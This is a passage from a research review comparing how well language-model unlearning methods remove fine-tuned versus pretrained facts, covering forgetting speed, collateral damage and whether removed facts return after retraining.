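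The forget sets also differed. The forget set for a fictitious author was the exact text that had taught the model about that author, while the one for a celebrity was a set of newly written questions. Ma and colleagues' work on the chat model suggests that this difference matters. When they replaced an author's 20 original question-answer pairs with 20 pairs that the model generated itself, the forget quality of NPO dropped from 0.53 to 0.09, and the ROUGE-L score on the original questions rose from 0.30 to 0.50. So part of the reason a fictitious author seems easier to remove is that the training text is available, which is rarely true for a celebrity.

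### Damage to general ability

The largest reported difference between the two kinds of fact comes from *PULSE*, which used LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that answers questions about images as well as text. For invented facts, *PULSE* fine-tuned the model on 100 fictional people, each with one photograph of a face and ten questions, then removed 50 of these people and tried to keep the other 50. For pretrained facts, it started with 153 celebrities and chose 45 about whom the model already answered accurately, then removed 20 and tried to keep 25.

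Gradient ascent, its KL variant and NPO all lowered accuracy on the removed people, whether fictional or real. The model's score on MMBench, a standard test of skills such as recognizing objects and reading charts, fell by at most about 10% of its original value when the fictional people were removed, but by over 90% when the celebrities were removed. The researchers suggest that during pretraining the model learns how a celebrity relates to many other people and things, which makes it hard to remove only the celebrity. The number of targets can't explain the difference, because there were fewer celebrities than fictional people.

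However, the training method, rather than the kind of fact, could have caused the collapse. The researchers state that they used LoRA for both fine-tuning and unlearning in their experiments on fictional people, but they don't mention LoRA for the celebrity experiment. If they updated the original weights directly in that experiment, it differed from the others in both the kind of fact and the kind of update.

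Another of their tests shows how much such a choice can matter. LLaVA has a projection matrix, which converts the output of its image-processing part into a form the language model can use. When the researchers applied gradient ascent to both the projection matrix and the language model, the score on MMBench, a test of general ability, fell from 75.1 to 71.1, a loss of about 5%. When they updated the language model alone, it fell to 48.8, a loss of about 35%. The model forgot nearly the same amount in text, with accuracy on text-only questions about the removed people at 35.2% in the first case and 33.2% in the second.

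General ability can also collapse when the targets are invented. The researchers removed the same number of fictional people, 50, in five batches of ten instead of all at once. By the fifth batch, the model had lost almost all of its general ability. This experiment used LoRA throughout and involved only injected facts. A near-total loss on MMBench therefore doesn't prove that the facts came from pretraining, because too much unlearning can also cause it.

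It is hard to tell whether the celebrity experiment involved more unlearning than the single-step experiment on fictional people. In a table comparing benchmarks, Chew and colleagues list the choice of training settings in PULSE as unreported. The PULSE researchers also didn't stop training at the same level of forgetting in both experiments, which would have made the damage comparable. Their result is consistent with pretrained facts being harder to remove cleanly, but we can't tell from it how much of the difference between 10% and 90% is due to the kind of fact.

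### Speed of forgetting

Chew and colleagues used LoRA for unlearning on both kinds of fact, so their comparison doesn't have this problem. They also matched the subjects more closely, comparing real people with fictitious people, and real landmarks with fictitious ones such as the Opal Tower, supposedly in Sydney. They added 40 invented people and 40 invented landmarks by fine-tuning. The real people and landmarks come from GEMMU, their benchmark of 139 real concepts, which also covers car brands and fruits.

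They then applied NPO with identical settings and plotted performance on the forget set, as a share of its starting level, after each pass through the data. Performance dropped sharply within the first pass for the invented people and landmarks but declined much more slowly for the real ones. The pattern was the same in LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B.

The gap shrank when Chew and colleagues averaged the curves over eight unlearning methods, although the injected facts still disappeared faster. They explain that some methods barely caused forgetting and others destroyed the model entirely. Neither outcome can show much difference between the two kinds of fact, so the average is a weak test. But averaging leaves NPO as the only method with separate curves in the main comparison, and NPO came last of nine methods on the real concepts.

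Chew and colleagues criticize other benchmarks for using the same settings for every unlearning method, yet they also use shared settings to compare real and invented concepts. This is more defensible because the method stays the same and only the facts change, but the size of the gap between real and invented concepts may still depend on the learning rate. When they trained Qwen3-VL to answer "I don't know" about real fruits, accuracy on one type of question stayed essentially unchanged after eight passes at all but the highest of the four learning rates they tried.

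Such models may also learn invented people poorly in the first place. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, by Kwon, Kim and colleagues, reports that models that handle images often fail to memorize the fictitious identities in unlearning benchmarks, which makes the later unlearning results unreliable. A fact may disappear quickly just because the model learned it weakly. Chew and colleagues' curves can't rule this out, because they start at 100% however well the model had learned the facts.

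The curves show how fast performance fell on the targets, but not how much it fell on other knowledge. Chew and colleagues address the effect on other knowledge with a mathematical argument instead of a matching experiment. They also acknowledge that facts injected by full fine-tuning might behave differently from facts injected with LoRA.

### The same real facts with and without fine-tuning

Unlike the other three teams, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (*Anatomy of Unlearning*, 2026) kept the content the same and changed only the training. Their benchmark is called DUET, or DUAL in the version of the study titled *The Dual Nature of Unlearning*.

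DUET contains 28,600 questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It includes only questions to which Llama-3.1-8B already gave an answer close to the correct one. DUET ranks the facts by popularity, using the number of Wikipedia links for the two things that each fact connects. For example, the capital of Poland is a popular fact, and the founder of the juice company Welch's is a rare one.

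Borisiuk and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B as released with a version they had also fine-tuned, using LoRA, on all 28,600 questions and answers. They tried to remove either the rarest 5% or the most popular 5% of the facts about cities (482 facts in each case) from each version, and tested retention on 500 other city facts. Both versions had the same architecture and pretraining, and the facts were identical, so any difference between them must come from the fine-tuning rather than from differences between invented and real people.

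The table gives ROUGE-L scores after two passes of unlearning at a learning rate of 0.00002. Lower scores are better for the facts to be removed, and higher scores are better for the retained facts.

| Facts to remove | Method | Removed facts, as released | Removed facts, fine-tuned | Retained facts, as released | Retained facts, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Before unlearning | 0.691 | 0.987 | 0.871 | 0.990 |
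| Rare | Gradient ascent | 0.476 | 0.350 | 0.717 | 0.931 |
| Rare | Gradient difference | 0.465 | 0.756 | 0.779 | 0.987 |
| Rare | NPO | 0.450 | 0.428 | 0.790 | 0.944 |
| Popular | Before unlearning | 0.766 | 0.935 | 0.871 | 0.990 |
| Popular | Gradient ascent | 0.918 | 0.206 | 0.864 | 0.733 |
| Popular | Gradient difference | 0.908 | 0.220 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| Popular | NPO | 0.922 | 0.364 | 0.888 | 0.849 |

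The contrast is sharpest for the popular facts. Gradient ascent cut the score on these facts from 0.935 to 0.206 in the fine-tuned model but raised it from 0.766 to 0.918 in the released model, where the other two methods raised it by similar amounts. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that, in the released model, the unlearning signal acts as further training on familiar facts. They recommend fine-tuning a model on popular facts before trying to remove them.

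For rare facts, gradient ascent and NPO also lowered the score much further in the fine-tuned model, even though that model started with a higher score. Gradient difference, by contrast, lowered the score by 0.23 in both models, which is a third of the released model's starting score but less than a quarter of the fine-tuned model's. After this, the fine-tuned model still scored 0.756, above the released model's 0.691 before any unlearning.

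Borisiuk and colleagues report that fine-tuned models retain 10% to 50% more than released models at the same learning rate. Their scores for rare facts fit this claim, but those for popular facts do not. After gradient ascent on popular facts, the fine-tuned model scored 0.733 on the retained facts and the released model scored 0.864. The released model had forgotten little of the targeted material by then, so little loss of other knowledge was to be expected. The retained facts were also among the 28,600 used for fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model started 0.12 higher on them.

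### When wording and accuracy disagree

A rise in ROUGE-L after gradient ascent is strange, because gradient ascent trains the model to make those answers less likely. Borisiuk and colleagues also had a DeepSeek language model judge whether each answer was factually correct, and its verdicts differed from the ROUGE-L results.

| Facts to remove | Method | Removed facts, as released | Removed facts, fine-tuned | Retained facts, as released | Retained facts, fine-tuned |
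|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Before unlearning | 0.584 | 0.773 | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Rare | Gradient ascent | 0.368 | 0.507 | 0.670 | 0.842 |
| Rare | Gradient difference | 0.358 | 0.572 | 0.747 | 0.853 |
| Rare | NPO | 0.349 | 0.521 | 0.745 | 0.828 |
| Popular | Before unlearning | 0.915 | 0.862 | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Popular | Gradient ascent | 0.804 | 0.261 | 0.752 | 0.555 |
| Popular | Gradient difference | 0.817 | 0.254 | 0.760 | 0.588 |
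| Popular | NPO | 0.793 | 0.276 | 0.823 | 0.683 |

The released model's answers about popular facts came closer to the wording of the reference answers, but their accuracy fell from 0.915 to 0.804, so the model was not relearning the facts. The training probably changed the form of its answers, perhaps by shortening them, so that the correct ones matched the reference wording better. Fine-tuning seems to have had a similar effect. It raised ROUGE-L on popular facts from 0.766 to 0.935 but lowered judged accuracy from 0.915 to 0.862.

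Even so, the main result for popular facts still holds. Judged accuracy fell by about 0.6 in the fine-tuned model and by only about 0.1 in the released one. The fine-tuned model also ended far below the released model's starting accuracy, so unlearning cancelled the additional fine-tuning and also suppressed answers that the model could give before it.

The result for rare facts mostly disappears. With gradient ascent, accuracy fell by 0.27 in the fine-tuned model and by 0.22 in the released one. With gradient difference, it fell slightly more in the released model. The fine-tuned model ended between 0.507 and 0.572, just below the released model's starting accuracy of 0.584. Fine-tuning had improved the model's knowledge of these facts, and unlearning removed little more than that improvement. Unlearning directly from the released model left accuracy on the rare facts much lower, at about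 0.36.

However, direct unlearning did more damage to the retained facts. For every point of accuracy that gradient ascent removed from the rare facts, the released model lost about 0.8 points on the retained facts, while the fine-tuned model lost less than 0.1. For popular facts, the losses were about 0.8 and 0.5. With gradient difference, the released model also lost more per point removed, for both rare and popular facts. With NPO, it lost less for popular facts, about 0.1 points compared with 0.3 in the fine-tuned model. These ratios are a fairer comparison than the raw scores because the two models forgot different amounts, but they are still rough because damage may not grow in proportion to forgetting.

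Borisiuk and colleagues also recorded where the correct answer ranked among all possible next tokens. In the released model, gradient ascent on rare facts moved the correct token from an average rank of about 9 to about 230. In the fine-tuned model, the average rank improved from about 111 to 50, even though the model's answers got worse. A few extreme cases can dominate an average rank, so this may mean little, but it is a reason to doubt that the fine-tuned model's wrong answers show that the facts are gone.

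### LoRA, full fine-tuning and other models

The facts in the fine-tuned model aren't injected facts in the usual sense, since the model learned them twice. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a late second exposure, which depends heavily on how the model was fine-tuned. Borisiuk and colleagues repeated the experiment but fine-tuned all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA. They still used LoRA for the unlearning. The table shows the ROUGE-L scores on the facts to be removed. Before unlearning, the fully fine-tuned model scored at least 0.994 on them.

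| Facts to remove | Method | LoRA fine-tuning, rate 0.00002 | Full fine-tuning, rate 0.00002 | Full fine-tuning, rate 0.00004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | Gradient ascent | 0.206 | 0.439 | 0.008 |
| Popular | Gradient difference | 0.220 | 0.821 | 0.044 |
| Popular | NPO | 0.364 | 0.997 | 0.214 |
| Rare | Gradient ascent | 0.350 | 0.991 | 0.369 |
| Rare | Gradient difference | 0.756 | 0.993 | 0.942 |
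| Rare | NPO | 0.428 | 0.987 | 0.312 |

After full fine-tuning at the original learning rate, NPO had no visible effect on popular facts, and none of the methods had much effect on rare ones. At that rate, the rare facts were harder to remove than in the released model, where all three methods lowered the score by more than 0.2. Doubling the rate let gradient ascent and NPO remove most of the facts. Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that LoRA makes unlearning more stable. Their result also means that fine-tuned facts are not always easier to remove than pretrained ones. They were easier to remove here when the model had relearned them through LoRA, the method that Chew and colleagues and *PULSE* used to inject all their invented facts.

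The model's confidence may explain the difference. In gradient ascent, the gradient on a correct token's logit is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it is a hundred times smaller at $p = 0.999$ than at $p = 0.9$. If full fine-tuning left the model almost certain of the answers, unlearning would start very slowly and then speed up, which would fit the large effect of doubling the learning rate. Borisiuk and colleagues don't test this explanation.

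Full fine-tuning had the opposite problem on a mixed set of facts from many subjects. All three methods reduced the score on the facts to be removed from at least 0.96 to below 0.15, and the model's output broke down almost completely. With LoRA fine-tuning on the mixed set, the removed facts ended with scores between 0.46 and 0.67. The retained facts scored between 0.73 and 0.75, compared with 0.49 to 0.69 for the released model. So the advantage in retention extends beyond facts about cities, at least with LoRA.

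Results also vary between models. Borisiuk and colleagues report that Qwen-2.5-7B behaved much like Llama, but Google's Gemma-7B often did not. On popular facts, gradient difference reduced the released Gemma's ROUGE-L score from 0.698 to 0.141, but the fine-tuned Gemma's only from 0.994 to 0.965. NPO showed the same reversal. They also found that the fine-tuned Gemma's scores dropped from nearly 1 to 0 within a narrow range of learning rates, so a slightly different rate could have changed the result.

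The fine-tuned Gemma did forget more on rare facts, where its judged accuracy fell from 0.77 to about 0.32 under all three methods. But Borisiuk and colleagues had selected the facts by testing Llama, and the released Gemma's accuracy on them was only 0.21, so fine-tuning probably taught Gemma many of them for the first time. These are the closest thing in the study to real facts added by fine-tuning, and they were easy to remove. This is tentative evidence, from one model at one learning rate, that when a fact was learned affects unlearning more than whether it was invented.

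In every combination of model version and method that Borisiuk and colleagues tested, scores on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, changed by no more than 3%. Most of the damage was to other facts about cities. MMLU scores also barely changed in RWKU's experiments on individual celebrities. Removing pretrained facts from a text model can therefore damage related knowledge without destroying general ability, and much of the 90% loss in *PULSE* probably came from its particular model and training settings.

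### Which sense of "easier" each study supports

None of the four teams retrained a model to see whether the removed facts came back, and none measured the distance to a reference model when comparing the two kinds of fact. Their evidence is therefore limited to the speed or extent of forgetting and to collateral damage.

| Study | Do fine-tuned facts disappear faster or further? | Does removing them cause less collateral damage? |
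|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Not the main finding | Less to pretrained knowledge, but more to other injected facts |
| *PULSE* | Both kinds declined; speed not compared | Yes for general ability, but LoRA may explain part of the gap |
| Chew and colleagues | Yes under NPO; the gap is smaller on average over eight methods | Supported only by a mathematical argument |
| Borisiuk and colleagues | Yes for popular facts in Llama with LoRA; little difference in accuracy for rare facts; often reversed in Gemma or after full fine-tuning | Yes for rare facts in Llama with LoRA; mixed for popular facts |

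## Whether removed facts come back after retraining

A model that gives wrong answers after unlearning may still have the right ones stored in its weights. In October 2024, Deeb and Roger published a test for this and ran it on three sets of pretrained facts and one set of injected facts. In their first results, both kinds of fact came back after retraining. A reviewer's question then led to the discovery of a mistake in the injected set. With the corrected set, two of the three unlearning methods seemed to have removed the injected facts from the weights.

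### How the retraining test works

Clever prompting can miss knowledge that a model still has. In one experiment from *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent cut the accuracy of the language model Yi-6B on a task from 78.9% to zero. Jailbreaks, examples in the prompt and rounding the weights to four bits all failed to restore it, but retraining brought accuracy back to 78.2%. Retraining is an imperfect test, though, because it may teach the model the facts again.

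Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by splitting the facts the model was supposed to forget into two parts, T and V. They retrain the unlearned model on T and measure its accuracy on V. The facts must be independent, so that learning T doesn't help the model guess V. For example, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help with guessing when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain.

Deeb and Roger count the answers in V as removed if the weights contain no information about them. In that case, and if the facts in T contain no information about those answers either, training on T cannot raise accuracy on V above guessing. Accuracy well above guessing after training on T therefore shows that the information was still in the weights.

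Low accuracy is weaker evidence, because retraining may have failed to recover facts that are still in the network. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the network. Training on T might then uncover the facts in T and leave those in V hidden.

As an example of a recovery rate, suppose V contains 157 questions with four options each. After retraining on T, the original model answers 102 correctly and the unlearned model answers 92:

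$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{92/157}{102/157} \approx 0.90$$

A model that guesses gets about 39 of the 157 questions right, which gives a recovery rate of 38%, so even complete removal would not bring the rate down to zero. The lowest rate a method can reach depends on how well the original model knew the facts. If the original model had answered 154 questions correctly, guessing would give a rate of only 25%.

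### The four sets of facts

Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B. It had learned three of the sets in pretraining, and they taught it the fourth by fine-tuning.

| Set | Example | Learned in |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 | Pretraining |
| MMLU | The resistance in a wattmeter's moving-coil circuit should be high | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Linux's "seccomp" mode restricts the system calls a process can make | Pretraining |
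| Random Birthdays | Aidan Li was born in 1965 | Fine-tuning |

WMDP-Deduped is a reduced version of the hazardous-knowledge benchmark. The original contains near-duplicate questions and questions that test a skill, such as reading code, more than a fact. Either kind could let a model use what it learned from T to answer questions in V. Deeb and Roger filtered the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785, accepting that most of the questions they discarded were probably harmless to keep. They built Random Birthdays from randomly generated names and dates.

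The unlearning methods tested were gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers. The forget set consisted of plain statements of each fact, written by GPT-4o, while the retraining and the final test used multiple-choice questions. The strength of each method was set so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%, because the test would be meaningless if unlearning ruined the model.

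Deeb and Roger used four-fifths of each set as T and the remaining 157 questions as V. They retrained for six passes at each of six learning rates and reported accuracy at the best pass and learning rate, averaged over two choices of V. They estimated the uncertainty from the number of questions at no more than about 5.5 percentage points.

### Pretrained facts came back

The recovery rate for the three sets of pretrained facts was at least 88% with every method. For example, if the original model scored 65% after retraining, the unlearned model would score at least 57%. Since guessing would score 25%, a score of 57% would mean that about four-fifths of the knowledge had survived.

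On Years, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set had also fallen to 25%, the level of guessing, but retraining still restored much of the accuracy on the facts to be forgotten. They could often recover the facts even when they dropped the retain set, so the need to protect other knowledge does not explain why so much of the knowledge remained after unlearning.

They also tested RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material to make later fine-tuning harder. When they tried a wider range of learning rates, retraining the RepNoise model recovered as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model.

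Retraining on very little data can bring removed facts back. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* cites an experiment in which RMU had reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 29.9%. Training on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to hundreds of other questions, so it must still have had most of that knowledge.

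### The birthdays and the correction

In the first versions of the paper, the birthdays also came back. Then a reviewer for ICLR, a machine learning conference, asked about duplicate names. Deeb and Roger found that a few names had accidentally appeared more than once with different birthdays. They replaced the duplicates with new names and reran the experiment.

With the corrected set, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it was still high for RMU. A model that has learned the birthdays answers nearly all of them correctly, so a recovery rate of 35% corresponds to an accuracy of about 35%. That is far below the roughly 57% in the example for pretrained facts, even though the model knew the birthdays much better to begin with.

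Deeb and Roger also ran the retraining on a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it reached 31.2%. This is slightly above 25%, perhaps because they report the best of several passes and learning rates, which favors lucky results. An unlearned model that scores just under 35% is therefore hard to distinguish from one that never learned the birthdays. General collapse is unlikely to explain the low score, because damage to the retain set was capped.

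RMU's result may differ because RMU scrambles activations, which can prevent the model from using a birthday that it still stores. The other two methods train directly on the answers. Deeb and Roger did not test this explanation, and training on the answers did not remove the pretrained facts.

It is unclear why a few duplicate names had reversed the result. Answers leaking from T to V would not explain it if the same name appeared in both parts with different birthdays, because retraining would then have taught the model a wrong answer to the question in V, which should have lowered its score. Deeb and Roger report that the new result held across several rounds of fine-tuning and unlearning, so it was probably not a fluke of one run.

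By the time the revised paper appeared in February 2025, Deeb and Roger had warned that tests on facts added by fine-tuning, as in TOFU, are probably unreliable for studying unlearning because they may make methods look better than they are. They said they did not know how serious the problem was, since they had seen it in only one dataset.

### Hiding birthdays on purpose

Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still contained the birthdays to check whether the test could detect them. If it could not, a low recovery rate would be little evidence that the birthdays had been removed.

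Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. The researchers first fine-tuned it on the birthdays with the upper 16 layers frozen, until it answered 98% correctly. All the changes that stored the birthdays were therefore in the lower half. Next they froze the lower half and applied gradient difference to the upper half alone. This could stop the model from giving the answers, but it could not erase anything from the lower layers, because their weights no longer changed.

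The retain set consisted of other random birthdays, so the model could not succeed by refusing to answer all birthday questions and had to hide the birthdays of particular people. The unlearning worked only after an extensive search for settings. Accuracy fell to 35%, but retraining on T brought it back to 83%. In the November 2024 version of the paper, before the correction, the figures were 32% and 92%.

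So the retraining test can find hidden birthdays, even when only some are hidden. This makes it more likely that gradient difference had removed the birthdays rather than hidden them in the main experiment, where it could change every layer. The experiment also shows that injected facts are not always easy to remove, since the same kind of fact and the same basic method gave opposite results depending on which layers the unlearning could change.

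### Are random birthdays simply too isolated to come back?

The model learned the birthdays at a different stage of training from the other three sets, and the birthdays are also completely random. A reader of Deeb and Roger's work suggested that this randomness is why retraining doesn't bring the birthdays back. Nothing connects Aidan Li's year of birth to Alla Nelles's, so the model has to memorize each one separately. According to this explanation, separate memories are easier to erase, and retraining on some of them cannot restore the rest. Chew and colleagues similarly describe injected facts as relatively isolated from a model's other knowledge.

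Roger replied that the facts in the other sets also seem largely unrelated to one another, especially the exact years of historical events. The three pretrained sets came back to a similar extent, and only the birthdays did not. If isolation were the cause, recovery should have increased from the birthdays to Years, then WMDP, then MMLU. Roger considers the isolation explanation plausible but finds more support for the idea that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to undo.

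The claim that retraining cannot bring back isolated facts doesn't fit the other results. The facts in the layer-freezing experiment were also random birthdays, and most of them came back. They came back after RMU too. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies shared sentence structure as an important reason that training on one set of data can revive another. Every birthday question has the same structure, so by that account the birthdays should have been easy to revive if they were still in the model.

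Isolated facts may still be easier to erase. Roger's comparison with Years is only partly convincing, because the dates of historical events have connections that random birthdays lack. For example, Juan Carlos became king just after Franco's death, so a model that has learned when Franco died can work out the year he became king even if it has lost the direct answer. Recovery was similar across the three pretrained sets, which counts against a gradual effect of isolation, but facts with no connections could still differ sharply from facts with some. To separate isolation from the timing of learning, researchers would have to put the same random facts into pretraining.

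### A rerun with different results

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, ran the retraining test on all four sets, using Llama 3 8B and another open model, Zephyr 7B. The table shows their results for the birthdays and Years as percent accuracy.

| Model and method | Birthdays, unlearned | Birthdays, retrained | Years, unlearned | Years, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
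| **Llama** (originally 99.3 and 63.2) | | | | |
| Gradient ascent | 23.5 | 87.2 | 25.9 | 50.6 |
| Gradient difference | 64.9 | 80.2 | 25.9 | 68.3 |
| RMU | 36.3 | 88.5 | 24.2 | 68.3 |
| Wrong answers | 61.7 | 73.8 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| NPO | 71.3 | 78.3 | 26.5 | 67.7 |
| Guo and colleagues' method | 36.9 | 43.9 | 25.9 | 36.0 |
| **Zephyr** (originally 96.1 and 56.3) | | | | |
| Gradient difference | 32.5 | 46.5 | 26.0 | 58.9 |
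| RMU | 46.5 | 54.1 | 20.9 | 59.5 |
| Wrong answers | 35.7 | 47.5 | 24.1 | 58.9 |
| NPO | 47.1 | 55.4 | 24.1 | 56.3 |
| Guo and colleagues' method | 26.8 | 47.1 | 25.3 | 28.5 |

The results for Llama conflict with those of Deeb and Roger. After retraining, accuracy on the birthdays returned to between 74% and 89% under the five standard methods. But with gradient difference and training on wrong answers, the two methods that had worked for Deeb and Roger, accuracy was still above 60% before retraining. Most of those birthdays had never disappeared, so we can't tell from these runs whether a removed birthday will return.

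The gradient ascent result is harder to explain away, because unlearning reduced accuracy on the birthdays to chance and retraining then restored it to 87%. Guo and colleagues may have used the earlier dataset with duplicate names, or different settings for unlearning and retraining. Until someone repeats the experiment with the corrected dataset and matched settings, the birthday result is less certain than it looks from Deeb and Roger's paper alone.

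The Zephyr results are closer to the original finding. After standard unlearning and retraining, accuracy on Years returned to at least its starting level, while accuracy on the birthdays reached only 48% to 58% of its starting level. These percentages are relative to the original model's accuracy before any retraining, so they are not quite Deeb and Roger's recovery rate, but the difference between the two kinds of fact is large.

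Guo and colleagues measure recovery as accuracy after retraining minus accuracy before it, which favors methods that remove little. On birthday questions with Llama, accuracy recovered by 7 points for both NPO and their method, though the model still answered 78% of the questions correctly after NPO and only 44% after their method. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes the same criticism, and compares methods at points where they have caused nearly the same amount of forgetting.

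### Newer methods and pretrained facts

Guo and colleagues designed their method to address the problem that the retraining test exposed. They believe ordinary unlearning mostly changes a few layers, which then hide knowledge stored elsewhere. Their method first applies gradient difference to the whole model, then finds the blocks of layers where the forget set produces the largest gradients. It puts these blocks back into the original model, freezes everything around them and unlearns again, so the surrounding layers cannot change to hide the knowledge.

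Pretrained facts usually come back more than invented ones after retraining, but the opposite happened on Zephyr. Accuracy on Years was only 28.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy on the invented birthdays rose to 47.1%.

Other recent methods have also kept pretrained facts from returning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports an accuracy on Years of 31.7% after unlearning and 33.7% after retraining. Deeb and Roger's figure of 88% therefore applies to the methods they tested in 2024 and does not necessarily hold for pretrained facts unlearned with other methods.

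*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a similar result for real facts on five topics. After 1,000 steps of retraining on two of the topics, the model answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. But this is a weaker test than Deeb and Roger's, which drew T and V at random from the same set, because retraining on one topic might leave facts about another hidden. In a variant that retrained on up to ten individual questions, at most one held-out answer came back, though only 10 to 18 questions were left to test.

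### Private details that came back

*PrivUn* (2026) tests whether short fine-tuning brings back unlearned personal details from Enron emails and news text. After fine-tuning, the unlearned models gave between about 53% and 66% of the details, although most had given less than 1% when asked directly beforehand. For comparison, the original model gave 60.6% and a reference model gave 13.1%, also after short fine-tuning.

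Dividing by the original model's 60.6%, as Deeb and Roger do, gives recovery rates of roughly 88% to 109% for the unlearned models, compared with 22% for the reference model. Some of the unlearned models received ten passes of fine-tuning instead of three, so the figures are not perfectly comparable, but the unlearned models were still much closer to the original than to the reference model.

The original model seems to have learned these details in further training rather than in its first pretraining, because a reference model exists and repeating pretraining to make one would have been very expensive. If so, facts learned late can come back as readily as Deeb and Roger's pretrained facts. The details in emails and news stories are more connected to each other than random birthdays are, which would fit the explanation based on isolation. But the texts, models and settings all differ from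 those in the birthday experiment, so this is only a hint.

### When recovery is a poor measure

Low recovery can also mean that unlearning has badly damaged the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), three unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had lost their general abilities recovered by at most about one percentage point. The methods that looked best before retraining showed the most recovery afterwards. With Zephyr-7B, retraining after gradient ascent raised accuracy on the targeted knowledge by 16.5 points, but much of that gain came from repairing the damaged model, since general accuracy also rose from 26.3% to 54.5%.

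Measured recovery also depends on how answers are scored. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* scores multiple-choice questions by either the model's most likely answer letter or its most likely answer text. On WMDP's biology questions, retraining brought accuracy by letter back to around the original level, but accuracy by text recovered much less, especially after NPO. Deeb and Roger's test also uses multiple-choice questions, so their recovery rates might be lower in another format. The format could hardly explain the gap between birthdays and pretrained facts, since it was the same for both.

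A more basic problem with TOFU is that its facts are not independent enough for the test. In an experiment from the same paper, Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, was fine-tuned on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the fictitious authors. It then did significantly better on questions about other authors it had never encountered, so some answers must be guessable from patterns across the dataset.

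If an unlearned TOFU model improves on V after training on T, it may have either recovered what it once learned or picked up these patterns for the first time. The benchmark *BLUR* (2025) includes retraining tests for Harry Potter and WMDP but not for TOFU. A retraining test on TOFU would need a control like the one Deeb and Roger used for the birthdays, in which a model that never saw the facts goes through the same retraining.

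## Experiments that plant facts during pretraining

Most of the direct comparisons can't show whether injected facts are fragile because they are isolated or because the model learned them late. One reason timing could matter, according to Chew and colleagues, is that many unlearning methods work like fine-tuning in reverse. This may be a fairly simple way to undo earlier fine-tuning.

Researchers can separate these explanations by putting invented facts into the pretraining data. Such facts are about as isolated as those about TOFU's fictitious authors, but there is no recent fine-tuning to reverse. The explanation is probably isolation if these facts are easy to remove, and timing if they are hard to remove. Planting facts also lets researchers control how often the model encounters each one, which they can't do with real facts about celebrities.

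### Frequent and rare biographies in small models

Krishnan and colleagues trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 million to 210 million weights, only on 10,000 invented biographies and questions about them. Each biography is six sentences long and gives a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Each sentence follows one of 50 templates, so one person "was born on" a certain date and another "took their first breath" on it.

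For half of the people, the training data included a biography and questions with answers, which taught the models how to answer questions. For the other half, it included only biographies. This second half was split into three equal groups. The "frequent" group had ten versions of each person's biography in the data, and the "rare" group had one. The third group was used to measure collateral damage.

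After 100 passes through the data, the models completed almost all of the biographies correctly. They also scored about 80% on questions about people they had seen only in biographies during training. Scores for the frequent group rose sooner but ended close to the others, so by this measure the models didn't know the frequent facts much better than the rest when unlearning began.

Krishnan and colleagues then removed one attribute at a time, such as the employer, using only question-answer pairs as the forget set. They kept the biographies as a second test. A model that has really forgotten a person's employer should be unable to answer the question or complete the biography's sentence about the employer.

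Their main method, which they call gradient ascent, also trains the model normally on a retain set, so it is a form of gradient difference. In the smallest model, it reduced scores on questions about employers to below 20% for both groups, but on biography completion the frequent group kept about 20 points more than the rare group. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO that doesn't use the original model's probabilities, showed a similar pattern. Training the model to answer "I don't know" left biography completion above 98% in both groups, so it had barely affected the model's knowledge of the facts.

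Unlearning also lowered scores for people outside the forget set, by about 25% on questions but only 10% on biographies. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore have been damage to the model's general ability to answer such questions.

The frequent facts survived unlearning better at every model size. Larger models also kept more of the biographies after they had stopped answering the questions, and Krishnan and colleagues infer that complete removal becomes harder as models grow. But the learning rate for unlearning was 0.00008 for the two larger models and 0.0002 for the two smaller ones, so gentler unlearning of the larger models may explain part of the trend.

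These biographies have no connection to anything outside a small artificial world, yet many of the facts remained in the model after it could no longer answer questions about them. This suggests that isolation alone doesn't make a fact easy to remove, but the evidence is limited because the forget set, unlike TOFU's, had a different form from the text that taught the facts. Krishnan and colleagues did not try unlearning on the biographies themselves.

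The frequent facts also appeared in more varied wording, because the ten versions of each frequent biography used newly chosen templates. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) suggests that variety has the opposite effect to frequency in fine-tuning, where facts taught through several paraphrases were easier to unlearn than facts taught through a single description. If this also holds in pretraining, the effect of frequency alone is larger than the 20-point gap.

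The models were trained on even the "rare" biographies at least 100 times, whereas a web corpus might mention a private individual only a few times.

### Counting real facts in a public corpus

Krishnan and colleagues next used OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining corpus, Dolma, is public. They counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", occur within 200 tokens of each other there. From each of three collections, they took a set of frequent facts and a set of rare ones, and they used facts of medium frequency as the retain set.

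| Facts | Median count, rare set | Median count, frequent set |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 |
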